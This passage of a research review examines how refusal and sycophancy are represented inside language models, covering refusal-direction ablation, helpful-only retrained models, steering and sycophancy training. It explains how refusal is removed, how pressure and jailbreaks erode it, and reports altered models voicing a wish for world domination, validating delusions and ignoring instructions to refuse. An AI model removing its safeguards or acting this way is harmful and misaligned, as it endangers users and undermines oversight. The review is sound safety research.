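The simplest way for refusal and sycophancy to share machinery would be for their directions to overlap. If the cosine between the two directions were well away from zero, deleting one would change the reading along the other, as in the overlap calculation given earlier. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose activations have 3,584 numbers, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√3584, or 0.017, so a cosine of −0.1 would almost certainly not be chance. But with a refusal reading of 5, deleting the refusal direction would then raise the sycophancy reading by only 0.5, perhaps too little to change what the model writes.

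The two behaviours could also depend on shared components. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring information from earlier words to later ones, and a block that then processes each word's activation separately. If one of these components reduces praise in response to the refusal signal, ablating that signal would stop the reduction. Cosine similarity might not reveal this, because it compares two directions at a single layer, while the influence passes from one layer to the next.

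Finally, refusal and caution might share an upstream cause. An early signal that a plan is dangerous could trigger a refusal by one route and a warning by another. Refusals and warnings would then be correlated across prompts, but ablation would stop only the refusals. A shared cause would therefore count against the first explanation.

### Tracing both behaviours through one model

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, traced refusal and sycophancy through the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They treated the model as a network of connected components and looked for circuits, which are sets of connections that carry most of an effect. For each behaviour, they searched for the connections that produce the reading along its direction and for the later ones that turn a change in that reading into words. They tested each circuit by keeping its normal values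 while giving every other connection values from a run without the effect, and then by doing the reverse.

Refusal relied on a small circuit. After the researchers removed the refusal reading at layer 15, 699 of the model's 260,956 connections (0.27%) were enough to rebuild 98.8% of it. In a separate test, they disabled the 3,000 connections that contributed most to the reading, and the refusal rate on 64 harmful prompts fell from 93.8% to 20.3%. A score for how strongly the model leaned towards refusing fell from 4.9 to −9.7, which means the odds went from about 140 to 1 in favour of refusing to about 17,000 to 1 against.

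The researchers then left those connections disabled and restored a single number for each word of the prompt, its refusal reading at layer 15. The score rose to 4.1, which recovered 94.2% of the loss. Disabling random sets of connections had barely lowered the score. The result agrees with the 2024 finding that one direction largely controls refusal, but it describes a score taken just before the model replies, after one kind of damage, so it doesn't mean that refusal always depends on one number.

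Sycophancy was harder to locate. The researchers asked the model the same questions under two instructions, one to answer sycophantically and one to answer independently. They then replaced parts of the sycophantic run's activations at layer 20 with the matching parts from the independent run. They measured how much of the instruction's effect on the model's preference for sycophantic answers each replacement removed.

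| What they replaced | Share of the effect removed |
|---|---|
| The reading along a persona vector for sycophancy | 29.7% |
| Everything except that reading | 48.5% |
| The whole activation | 80.8% |

The replacements were separate experiments, so the shares need not add up. The persona vector accounted for less than a third of the natural change, but steering along it lowered the average sycophancy score from 80.2 to 38.7, and nearly all of that effect passed through 2,998 connections. Steering along a direction can therefore change a behaviour effectively even when the model produces that behaviour mainly by other means.

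This limits what the overlap calculation can predict. The formula measures sycophancy along one direction, but in this model much of what makes an answer sycophantic lies outside that direction. Even an exact cosine between the refusal direction and the persona vector would not show how ablation changes the rest of the activation.

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu did not compare the refusal and sycophancy circuits, so their study doesn't settle whether the two behaviours share components. Nor does the difference in size, because a small circuit can lie entirely inside a large one. The smallest complete circuit that met their standard for rebuilding a sycophancy reading had 16,451 connections, from the same pool of 260,956. Two random sets of 699 and 16,451 connections from that pool would have about 44 in common (699 × 16,451 / 260,956). Real circuits would probably share more, since some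 connections carry information needed for any reply. An overlap would therefore be evidence of shared machinery only if it were larger than the overlap between circuits for two unrelated behaviours.

### The missing cosine

No published study appears to report the cosine between a refusal direction and a sycophancy direction. The Qwen study found both directions at the same layer of the same model, so reporting it would have taken only one more calculation.

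*TrustMI* (2026) also built refusal and sycophancy directions, in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, but compared each only with a third direction, for how much the model relies on what its user says. The cosine similarities averaged less than 0.02 in absolute value, so the directions compared were nearly perpendicular on average. This doesn't establish the angle between refusal and sycophancy, because two directions perpendicular to a third can be at any angle to each other.

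The closest published figures are the modest cosines Zhong and Li found between refusal and the compliant character, though that character was not a flatterer. Their steering experiments are more useful because they show how two nearly perpendicular directions can interact. They first steered a Llama model towards the compliant character, which nearly eliminated refusals, and then tried to restore refusals by adding the refusal direction. When they added it at layer 14, the model still refused only 2.6% of harmful requests. Adding it at layer 22 raised that to 43%, and adding it at layers 22 and 24 raised it to 66%. The compliant character seems to block the refusal signal after the model has computed it, which a cosine at one layer would not reveal.

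*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) gives similar grounds for caution about sycophancy. Steering along directions for critical roles achieved 68–98% of the effect of a direction built to control sycophancy, even though their cosines with that direction were below 0.17. Steering towards a scientist role reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but in Qwen, steering away from that role reduced it. A cosine near zero would therefore weaken the first explanation without refuting it.

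A cosine can also be low because one of the directions was measured badly. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, looked for a direction that would predict whether a model was about to abandon a correct answer under pressure. They scored each candidate by how often it ranked a case where the model gave in above one where it kept its answer, so 0.5 is chance. Scores reached 0.81 for Qwen and 0.71 for Llama on the examples used to find the directions, but fell to 0.58 and 0.55 on new questions. The same method perfectly detected whether the user had objected, so it could find a clear direction when one existed.

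A measured direction that is mostly noise will be nearly perpendicular to almost everything. For example, if a measured sycophancy direction has a cosine of 0.5 with the true one and the rest is noise, a true cosine of −0.3 with refusal would be measured as about −0.15. Researchers who report a low cosine should therefore also show that both directions predict behaviour on new examples. The two models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and larger ones may represent giving in more clearly.

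Behavioural side effects offer another clue. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) removed the refusal direction from three models, separately steered the models against bias and against invented facts, and measured the effects on other behaviours. Social behaviours were the most vulnerable, worsening by up to 76%, the worst result from any of the interventions. These behaviours include uncritical agreement with the user, favouring particular brands, claiming human traits and prolonging conversations. The researchers make no claim about mechanism, and these side effects, like those in the stock experiment, don't establish that refusal and sycophancy overlap internally.

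### Several kinds of sycophancy

Looking for one cosine may be a mistake, because a model can represent different kinds of sycophancy differently. In the arithmetic experiments described at the start, Vennemeyer and colleagues found separate directions for praise, false agreement and correct agreement. In the main model's early layers, agreement was distinct from disagreement, but correct and false agreement were not distinct from each other. They became almost perfectly separable between layers 20 and 30, and then their directions partly converged again. Praise was already distinct by layer 8. The meaning of a cosine between refusal and "agreement" would therefore depend on the layer where it was measured.

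The praise direction is the most relevant of these to a reply like "Bold move, and a smart one!" Vennemeyer and colleagues did not distinguish deserved praise from flattery, so the direction represents compliments in general. Researchers could still use it to test whether removing refusal makes a model more complimentary.

False agreement may take more than one form. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared conversations about false claims with conversations about strong opinions. The model first corrected the claim or stayed neutral about the opinion, and then the user pushed back. Accepting the false claim counted as factual sycophancy, and adopting the user's opinion counted as opinion sycophancy. Opinion sycophancy is closer to endorsing someone's plan, since a plan is rarely true or false.

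In Gemma 3 12B, the directions for opinion sycophancy and factual sycophancy were similar, with a cosine of 0.84, but in Llama 3.1 8B the cosine was −0.11. When used for steering in Llama, the opinion direction changed the rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 percentage points, while the factual direction changed it by only 19. A refusal direction in Llama could therefore overlap with the factual direction but have little to do with endorsing opinions. In Gemma, a refusal direction that overlapped with one would probably overlap with both.

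The components differ too. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examined questions that three models answered correctly until the user suggested a wrong answer. In a Llama model, a small set of attention heads brought the user's opinion to the point where the model forms its answer, starting around layer 12, before the model began retrieving an answer at layer 17. Disabling a few of those heads removed most of the false agreement and barely affected accuracy on questions without a suggestion. In the other two models, the opinion travelled through more heads.

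When the user only asked "Are you sure?", different heads suppressed the model's original answer and promoted a new one. This may help explain why base models in Yao and colleagues' study followed suggestions but mostly kept their answers when challenged. If the two behaviours rely on different components, chat training could strengthen one without the other. An ablated model could also become more likely to endorse a plan the user announces at the start without becoming more likely to back down when challenged.

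Not all the evidence supports separation. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) found that several kinds of sycophancy shared one dominant direction and differed only in smaller components. Adding the directions to neutral activations reproduced most of the corresponding behaviour, but deleting them from sycophantic activations changed it by less than 7%, presumably because the model carries the same information in other ways. The first explanation is therefore still possible. If the refusal and sycophancy directions are opposed, ablating refusal raises the sycophancy reading, which is more like adding the sycophancy direction than deleting it.

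Even if a model represents two behaviors separately, an edit aimed at one may also change the other. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) compared the sets of directions that a model used for sycophantic agreement and for agreement with facts. The two sets had a similarity of 0.15, compared with 0.32 for random divisions of the same data. But the steering direction overlapped about equally with both sets, so steering along it would affect both kinds of agreement.

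### Several kinds of refusal

Refusal divides in a similar way. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* examined 11 categories, including hate speech, help with crime, requests the model is unable to fulfil, questions with missing information, and harmless requests that sound dangerous. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for these categories typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Refusals based on safety or policy tended to resemble each other more than they resembled refusals for lack of ability or information.

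Despite these differences, steering along any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. The model refused both harmful and harmless requests more often, until it refused almost everything. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, such as by citing a policy, asking for missing details or deflecting the request. An analysis of smaller features suggested that this happens because the categories share a core of features and also have others specific to particular kinds of refusal.

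Ablating a direction was more selective than adding one. When the researchers ablated the safety direction, safety refusals collapsed, but the models still refused roughly 30–50% of requests that were unclear or beyond their abilities. Ablating a direction built from all 11 categories removed refusals much more broadly, so two "abliterated" models may have lost different kinds of refusal, depending on which requests their makers used to find the direction.

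The category closest to the savings plan is requests for unqualified professional advice. The study groups these with safety and policy, and ablating the safety direction sharply reduced refusals in that group. So an edit meant to stop a model from refusing to explain bombs can also make it refuse fewer requests for professional advice. If warnings about money depend on the same mechanism, ablation would weaken them, as the first explanation predicts. But refusing to give advice is different from advising against a plan, and the study did not measure warnings.

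*A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) found a similar pattern within sycophancy, where removing the representation of one category also changed the model's behaviour on others. Representations may partly overlap within refusal and within sycophancy without overlapping between the two.

### Recognising harm without refusing

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the best evidence against the idea behind the first explanation, that the refusal direction represents danger. If it did, ablating it would leave the model unable to tell that a plan was harmful, which could explain why the model carelessly encourages users.

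A chat model's template adds a few formatting markers after the user's last word. Zhao and colleagues read the activations at the last word of the request and at the last marker before the reply. They paid particular attention to the model's mistakes, where it had accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one, because in all other cases the requests it refused were exactly the harmful ones.

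At the last word of the request, the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, so a harmful request that the model went on to accept still resembled other harmful requests. At the last marker, they grouped by whether the model would accept or refuse, so the same request now resembled the harmless ones that it accepted. The model had apparently represented the request as harmful but still did not refuse it.

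Steering along either the harm direction or the refusal direction could make a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not distinguish the two. The researchers therefore followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. Recognising harm now required a word that sounds like acceptance. Steering a harmless request along the harm direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", which suggests that it could make the model decline a request without changing its judgement of the request's harmfulness.

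GPT-OSS, a newer OpenAI model with published weights, shows a similar separation. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports a cosine of 0.16 between its harm and refusal directions, so deleting the refusal direction would leave about 99% of the harm direction's length (√(1 − 0.16²) ≈ 0.99). This is compatible with the observation by Arditi and colleagues that harmful requests already produced activations along the refusal direction before chat training, because recognition of harm could feed the refusal signal without being the same thing.

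The harm signal also remained largely unchanged after Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful requests. A detector based on Qwen2's own harm signal correctly identified 75% of harmful requests disguised by persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model built to identify unsafe content.

A model without refusal may therefore encourage a plan that it still represents as harmful. When a user describes a burglary, the activations at the end of the message could mark the plan as harmful, just as they did in the original model, while the reply calls it brilliant. The first explanation would then require ablation to break the link between detecting harm and warning about it, rather than the detection itself. The second explanation doesn't require this, because a model trained to please could detect the harm and praise the plan anyway. The third doesn't require it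 either, because an accomplice usually knows that the robbery is a crime.

This remains an inference. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (Wang, Zou and Wu, 2026) describes the idea that a model knows a request is harmful but answers to please the user as a hypothesis that still needs an independent measure of harm recognition. The training result comes from models that learned to comply, whereas ablation alters activations throughout the model and could also affect its recognition of harm. The drop in Llama's moral accuracy after ablation suggests that it sometimes does. "Represents as harmful" means only that a direction in the model's activations separates harmful requests from harmless ones, which doesn't establish that the model believes the plan is wrong.

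Researchers could test the idea by giving the burglary plan to an original model and its ablated copy, recording each model's harm reading at the end of the user's message, and scoring the replies for encouragement. If the copy praised the burglary but its harm reading matched the original's, the edit would have left recognition of harm intact. A lower reading would suggest that the edit had weakened that recognition. The $40,000 plan would need a different measure, because a direction built from requests for help with crimes may not detect a legal but reckless use of the user's own money.

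## Does changing sycophancy change refusal?

If refusal and sycophancy share a cause, changing one should change the other. In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, Wang and colleagues tested this in September 2026 on three of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, with 2, 9 and 35 billion parameters. They hoped that a model less eager to please would be more willing to refuse harmful requests. All three were base models without chat training, but they already refused between 42% and 89% of such requests.

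### Finding a sycophancy feature

The researchers gave each model 1,400 requests that might lead it to please the user, such as bad plans, false premises and appeals for emotional validation. The model answered each request twice, once when told to be sycophantic and once when told to judge independently. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of program OpenAI used to find the "toxic persona", then scored tens of thousands of features in every answer. The researchers kept the feature whose average score rose most from the independent answers to the sycophantic ones.

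Steering showed that this feature helps cause sycophancy. In the 2B model, adding the feature made 87.7% of initially independent answers sycophantic, and subtracting it made 57.4% of initially sycophantic answers independent. The judge counted excessive flattery and validation as sycophancy, but not ordinary courtesy, so sycophancy here is fairly close to encouragement.

One seventh of the requests were harmful, and for those the sycophantic answer was the one that complied, so the feature had some connection with refusal from the start. That should have made a link between the two easier to find.

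### Why supplying the feature leaves less of it

The researchers then fine-tuned each model, or trained it further, on new examples, half of them sycophantic answers and half ordinary ones. In some versions, they also added the sycophancy feature to the model's activations throughout training and stopped adding it before testing.

Adding sycophancy to a model during training can make the model less sycophantic once the addition is removed. If something outside the model supplies the sycophancy that the training answers call for, the weights have less of it to learn, just as a child who rides a bicycle with stabilisers gets little practice at balancing.

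Wang and colleagues give a simplified model of this. Let *t* be the sycophancy reading that the training answers call for, *x*<sub>0</sub> the model's reading before training, and *d* the dose supplied from outside. Training pulls the model towards the answers with strength *w*, and the model resists change with strength *k*. The reading that the model learns to produce by itself is:

*x* = (*w*(*t* − *d*) + *kx*<sub>0</sub>) / (*w* + *k*)

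Suppose *t* is 8, *x*<sub>0</sub> is 0, *w* is 3 and *k* is 1. With no dose, the model learns a reading of 6. With a dose of 4, it learns a reading of only 3, which remains when the dose stops. With a dose of −4, the weights also have to offset the dose, so the model learns a reading of 9. The same feature can therefore make a model less or more sycophantic than ordinary fine-tuning would.

Other experiments at least partly support this account. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) got a similar effect with a written instruction instead of activations. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers in Spanish and capital letters while telling it that it always speaks Spanish. Without that instruction, the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals.

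In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on malicious answers and found that training pushed its activations further along a direction for malice. When they added that direction themselves during training, the push reversed. Cancelling the reversed push weakened the protection against learning malice but did not remove it, so compensation along one direction is only part of the explanation. When they instead added a sycophancy direction of the same size, the model still learned 95% of the malice it would otherwise have learned.

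### Direct refusal barely changed

In the 35B model, a dose of 5 cut sycophantic answers from 345 to 131 out of 400, 62.0% fewer than with ordinary fine-tuning. Refusals of plainly worded harmful requests rose by only 2.1%, or five more refusals across 296 requests.

In this test, reducing sycophancy did not increase refusal in the smaller models. In the 2B model, sycophancy fell by 43.0 percentage points and refusal fell by 7.1. In the 9B model, sycophancy fell sharply and refusal fell slightly. Refusal could have risen by only about 20 points in the 35B model, but by more than 50 in the 2B model, which refused fewer than half of the requests.

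Negative doses made all three models more sycophantic than ordinary fine-tuning did. Direct refusal stayed the same in the 9B model, rose slightly in the 35B model and fell modestly in the 2B model. This half of the test was less demanding for the 35B model because ordinary fine-tuning had already made about 86% of its answers sycophantic, leaving little room for an increase.

The researchers also repeated the training with three randomly chosen features for each model. At small doses, the sycophancy feature had a clearly stronger effect on sycophancy than the random features did. The gap in sycophancy between models trained with negative and positive doses of the same size averaged 36.8 points in the 2B model, 6.5 in the 9B and 41.0 in the 35B, compared with 1.2, 0.8 and 15.0 for the strongest random feature. However, random features could match or exceed the sycophancy feature's gains in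 direct refusal, so the five extra refusals in the 35B model are poor evidence that reducing sycophancy increased refusal.

These comparisons all start from models that had been trained on sycophantic answers. That training lowered direct refusal by about nine points in the 9B and 35B models, but not in the 2B model. It is hard to tell whether sycophancy caused the drop, because fine-tuning on harmless examples can also weaken refusal. Ibrahim and colleagues avoided this problem by including refusals in their training data, and their warm models refused about as often as before.

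### Refusal under pressure

The results changed when the user pushed for an answer. Wang and colleagues added a short appeal to each of the same 296 harmful requests, based on praise, trust, dependence or disappointment. The table shows how often each version refused.

| Model | Request | Base model | Ordinary sycophancy training | Training with the feature added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Direct | 41.9% | 41.9% | 75.7% |
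| 2B | With pressure | 65.2% | 57.4% | 75.0% |
| 9B | Direct | 87.2% | 78.4% | 76.7% |
| 9B | With pressure | 90.9% | 65.5% | 80.1% |
| 35B | Direct | 88.9% | 80.4% | 85.8% |
| 35B | With pressure | 91.9% | 64.2% | 90.5% |

After ordinary sycophancy training, the 35B model gave 82 fewer refusals under pressure. Adding the feature during training restored 78 of those 82, about 95%. It also restored more than half of the 9B model's lost refusals under pressure, although that model's direct refusal did not improve.

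The recovery in the 35B model does not seem to come from changes in borderline or garbled replies. Both fine-tuned versions refused 235 of the requests when asked directly. With pressure added, the ordinary version gave harmful help on 54 of these requests and the other version did not. No request showed the opposite pattern.

However, the contrast between direct and pressured requests is less clear than the main figures suggest. The 62.0% and the 95% come from different versions of the 35B model, trained with doses of 5 and 30 respectively. In the 2B model, direct refusal fell at a dose of 5 but rose by nearly 34 points at a dose of 10, more than refusal under pressure rose at that dose. A steady link between sycophancy and refusal would not produce this swing, and neither would complete independence unless the larger dose also changed something else.

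Changing sycophancy may well have changed refusal, but the researchers report no random-feature control for the pressure test. Without one, we can't tell whether lower sycophancy restored the refusals or whether a strong disturbance during training stopped the model from learning the sycophantic examples properly. In the 35B model, strong doses of random features could reduce sycophancy as much as the chosen feature did. The researchers also describe some of the training recipes in this part of the study as exploratory.

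The base models refused more often when the user applied pressure, possibly because pleading with a model not to refuse highlights that it might. In the two larger models, the appeals reduced refusals only after sycophancy training, which seems to have taught the models to give in to them.

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) treat sycophancy and jailbreaks as failures of consistency. In both cases, a model responds correctly to a plain prompt but incorrectly when the prompt contains an irrelevant cue, such as the user's opinion on a factual question or a story wrapped around a harmful request. Training models to respond as though the cue were absent reduced both failures.

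On this view, a sycophantic model may be able to refuse a plain request but give way when the user makes refusing seem unkind. However, Irpan and colleagues trained against sycophancy and jailbreaks separately and did not report whether fixing one helped with the other. Their two training methods worked about equally well against sycophancy, but on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, jailbreaks still succeeded 38.1% of the time with one method and 5.7% with the other. If the two failures were the same, each method should have worked about as well against one as against the other.

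### Steering with doubt

The first explanation also assumes that caution normally restrains a model's eagerness to please. The experiments on Qwen3.5 did not test this. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues came closer to testing it in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, where they made two models more doubtful and measured how often the models sided with the user.

The researchers took directions for three doubting or scrutinising roles (Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge) from the library Lu and colleagues made for their work on the Assistant Axis. Each direction runs from the model's default character towards the role, and nobody had designed it with sycophancy in mind. For comparison, the researchers built a sycophancy direction from about 2,000 labelled pairs of answers. They then gave Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B philosophical questions in which the user stated an opinion and the model chose between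 two answers.

| Steering | Change in how often Gemma sided with the user | Change in how often Qwen sided with the user |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built direction | −8.9 points | −20.9 points |
| Towards Skeptic | −9.6 points | −18.1 points |
| Towards Devil's Advocate | −8.7 points | −16.6 points |
| Towards Judge | −9.3 points | −4.4 points |

The researchers' main measure was the logarithm of the odds that the model would side with the user. It gave the earlier averages of 68% of the purpose-built direction's effect in Gemma and 98% in Qwen. Counting the answers that changed reverses the order, with about 103% in Gemma and 62% in Qwen. Qwen started with average odds of about 20 to 1 in the user's favour, and the roles reduced them to about 3 to 1, which often left its answer the same.

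Random directions barely affected Gemma, so its result probably reflects doubt. Qwen's result is weaker evidence because random directions also made Qwen less sycophantic on average. Their effects varied so much that the three roles' effects were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond that average.

The role directions were nearly perpendicular to the purpose-built sycophancy direction, with cosines below 0.17. In Gemma, the doubting roles pointed very slightly towards sycophancy along that direction, yet steering towards them made the model less sycophantic. Steering towards doubt can therefore reduce sycophancy even when the doubt direction isn't the opposite of the sycophancy direction.

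The experiment shows that extra doubt can reduce agreement, but it does not establish that removing doubt would increase it, which the first explanation depends on. Three agreeable roles (Peacekeeper, Pacifist and Collaborator) did not reliably make either model more sycophantic, although Qwen already sided with the user 84% of the time and had little room to increase. The effect of steering also did not change steadily between strongly away from a role and strongly towards it. The models only chose between two answers, so the main results do not measure praise.

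### Less agreement with everything

A model can become less sycophantic just by disagreeing more. To check for this, Kelkar and colleagues gave Qwen eight true claims and eight false ones. It still judged all 16 correctly when steered towards Skeptic or Judge. But the check was small, and the AI reviewer that graded the answers had information about how each one was produced.

In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan, an independent researcher, found a clear case of the problem in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Buchan had the user take opposite sides of each topic in separate conversations, for example preferring cats to dogs in one and dogs to cats in the other. A model that agrees both times is just following the user, whereas one that agrees only that dogs are better may have a stable preference. Some topics were factual, such as whether the earth is flat or round.

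Buchan subtracted the model's average activation before agreeing from its average activation before disagreeing, and steered along the resulting direction. On topics where the model had agreed with both sides, agreement fell by 89%. But the model also became less likely to agree with true statements, such as that the earth is round, by 14–20% depending on the analysis. Buchan would have missed this by testing only the false claims on factual topics, because the model already rejected nearly all of them.

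Before steering, the model agreed with the facts about as often as with the sycophantic topics. Steering with the direction produced a difference of 74.6 points between the two, compared with 7.3 for a random direction, so the direction did not simply push the model towards saying no. This fits the separate internal patterns described earlier for the two kinds of agreement.

The original prompt asked the model to talk like a friend. Without that instruction, the model agreed with both sides of the sycophantic topics only about 5% of the time, but steering did more harm to its factual answers. With a neutral prompt, a weaker dose of the same steering cut agreement with true statements from 100% to 70%, compared with a 3% drop under the friendly prompt. A direction found in friendly conversations may therefore do more damage in neutral ones, where there is hardly any sycophancy to remove.

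Training can have the same fault. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four models not to abandon correct answers when a user objected without giving a reason. On fact-checking questions, one Llama model gave in 32.9 percentage points less often, but it also corrected itself about 50 points less often when shown evidence that it was wrong. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compared many models and found a similar link between deferring to users and accepting information from a reliable source.

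Letting a model reason before it answers may weaken that link. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), giving in to the user and correcting a real mistake look like one tendency when a reply is cut short, but like two when the model can finish reasoning. Wang and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning and limited replies to about 200 words in their refusal tests, so models that reason before answering might respond to pressure differently.

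### Reversing the direction of the change

Buchan suggests that a direction for disagreement might overlap with the refusal direction, but did not test this. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, measured the cosine between sycophancy and refusal directions. They found in several models that sycophancy directions pointed partly against refusal and that steering towards sycophancy generally made refusal somewhat less common. The first explanation depends on this kind of opposition.

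This need not conflict with the results from Qwen3.5. With steering, any part of the added direction that opposes refusal immediately lowers the refusal reading. Training can make a model less sycophantic in many other ways, most of which may not change that reading.

All of these experiments changed sycophancy or doubt and then looked for other effects. Removing refusal could increase sycophancy even if changing sycophancy has little effect on refusal. The small change in direct refusal counts against a single mechanism that controls both behaviours, but it does not rule out the first explanation's narrower claim that refusal, or the caution that goes with it, limits sycophancy.

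Overlap between the two directions is a partial exception, because their cosine is the same in either order. If the refusal and sycophancy directions point partly against each other, the ablation formula given earlier predicts that removing the refusal direction will increase sycophancy wherever the refusal reading is strong.

The second explanation fits the separation between sycophancy and direct refusal more easily because it treats a model's manner and its willingness to help as separate. The pressure test also shows that a model's eagerness to please can sometimes overcome refusal when a user appeals to that eagerness. But because the test sets the two against each other, it doesn't show that a model would start praising harmful plans once refusal was gone.

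For the third explanation, the role directions are good evidence that character affects how readily a model agrees. They also show that a model can become less sycophantic when it moves away from the default assistant towards a sceptic. These experiments don't show which character, if any, a model moves towards when it loses refusal.

Siu and colleagues found side effects from removing the refusal direction itself, so their results are stronger evidence on this point than any of the training experiments. But the results cover only one way of removing refusal.

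## Does it matter how refusal was removed?

Unlike ablation, retraining gives a model answers to imitate, so two models that never refuse could treat people quite differently. Khursheed, Sosis and Roger (2026), in *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, studied both kinds of model and tested how they respond to users who are deluded or going through something painful, which most tests of altered models leave out.

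Researchers use helpful-only models to measure dangerous abilities, because an ordinary model may refuse questions about hacking or biology that it could answer. A helpful-only model is a good stand-in for the original only if the two are nearly the same apart from refusal.

### Five existing models

One of the five models tested was Jinx, a retrained version of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. Zhao and Dong (2025) report in *Jinx* that it refused none of a standard set of harmful requests, while the original refused 89%, and that its accuracy on graduate-level science questions was about four points lower. They did not measure tone, but they printed the openings of ten harmful answers from Jinx models of various sizes. The openings are businesslike, and none praises the user.

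The other four were an ablated Qwen3.5 with 35 billion parameters and helpful-only versions of three Claude models from Anthropic. The table lists the problems Khursheed and colleagues reported. A dash means they did not single out the model for that problem, but the model may still have had the problem to some degree.

| Model | Broad misalignment | Remaining refusals | Regret after harmful answers | Validated delusions |
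|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jinx | Often extreme | – | Often | Yes |
| Ablated Qwen3.5 | Some | – | – | Yes |
| Helpful-only Claude Sonnet 4 | Much rarer than in Jinx | – | – | Yes |
| Helpful-only Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | Often | Often | – |
| Helpful-only Claude Opus 4.5 | – | Sometimes | – | Yes |

Jinx gave its worst answers to eight open-ended questions that researchers use to detect emergent misalignment. It recommended dangerous or criminal acts, stated a wish for world domination and occasionally invented instructions to "ignore human laws and values". Sonnet 4's stated wishes were mostly for fewer restrictions so that it could help users better. These problems appeared when nobody had asked for anything harmful, as with the helpful-only GPT-4o that Wang and colleagues studied at OpenAI.

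Four of the five models supported users who expressed delusions. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that when a model learns not to refuse harmful requests, it may also learn not to question absurd statements. Sonnet 4.5, the only model they didn't name as supporting these users, still refused most often. That fits their suggestion, although one model is very little evidence.

Most of the models also kept helping with harmful requests when the system prompt (the instructions a developer gives a model before the conversation starts) told them to refuse. They could follow other system prompts. A neutral tool would presumably follow both kinds, so these models seem to have lost the ability to refuse, but not to have become more obedient in general.

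After giving a harmful answer, Jinx and Sonnet 4.5 often expressed regret and called the answer inappropriate when users asked about it. A willing accomplice would be unlikely to do this. But the user's question may sound disapproving, and an agreeable model might apologise for the same reason that it validates a delusion. Researchers could check this by having the user praise the harmful answer before asking about it. If the models then stopped expressing regret, their earlier regret was probably another form of agreement.

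### Retraining with a harmless control

The makers of these models have not published their training methods, so Khursheed and colleagues could not tell what caused the differences. They trained their own versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models to comply with harmful requests, and included mathematics problems in the training to preserve general ability.

The retrained models had many of the same faults. They were sycophantic, very often expressed regret when questioned, and tended to ignore instructions to refuse. They also became somewhat misaligned, generally more so as training went on. Haiku's misalignment was mostly subtle; for example, it expressed a wish for greater capabilities.

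Any further training can disturb a model, so the researchers ran a control in which harmless data replaced the compliance examples. The control models rarely complied with harmful requests and showed no egregious misalignment. The compliance examples therefore seem to have caused the misalignment. It is less certain that they caused the sycophancy, because the control result covers only compliance and misalignment. The control models were also trained only on example answers, whereas the main models then went through reinforcement learning.

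Haiku 4.5 is the best reason to think that validation of delusions really increased. In simulated conversations by Aquilina and colleagues, the original Haiku confirmed a user's delusion in fewer than 5% of turns. Khursheed and colleagues report sycophancy in their retrained models as a group. If that includes Haiku, its sycophancy was new rather than an existing habit masked by refusal. But the two studies used different conversations and judges, so the size of the change is unknown.

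### What the training answers teach

The model that wrote the compliant answers also matters. The researchers had three models answer the same harmful prompts and kept only answers that a judge rated as harmful. Training a Qwen model on each set of answers produced different amounts of misalignment. One of the researchers called these experiments cursory and concluded only that the amounts differed.

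Tone may be part of the reason. Someone who had spent a week on similar experiments replied to the study's forum post and described training models on compliant answers in several styles. They reported that plain instructions produced much less misalignment than openly obedient or enthusiastic answers. They also reported that answers to everyday harmful requests, such as ones about weapons and drugs, produced most of the misalignment, and that adding answers about torture and genocide made it no worse.

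This fits the third explanation's robbery example, in which only an enthusiastic answer pointed to an accomplice. The result for torture and genocide fits less well, since someone who helps with genocide is presumably a worse character than someone who helps with drugs. The reply gives no figures, so it's only a lead, but it is directly relevant to the cheerful models that prompted this inquiry. A developer who trains a model on gushing answers may also make it more likely to give malicious advice.

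Khursheed and colleagues also trained base models on harmless mathematics conversations, and the models learned to follow instructions on other subjects too. Yet some of them often refused harmful requests, although the conversations contained no refusals. So leaving refusals out of the training data does not guarantee that a model will never refuse.

When the researchers trained models to comply with harmful requests, base models often became more misaligned than finished chat models did. The rule of probability used for the third explanation gives one possible reason. A chat model has a well-established character, so a compliant answer is only weak evidence of a different one. The same answer can shift a base model more because its character is less settled.

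Suppose a base model starts at 60% careful adviser, 20% neutral tool and 20% accomplice, instead of the 90%, 8% and 2% used for the chat model. If the other invented numbers stay the same, one plain answer to the robbery request raises the accomplice's share to 30%, compared with 9% in the chat model, because that share started higher.

### Endorsement without warmth

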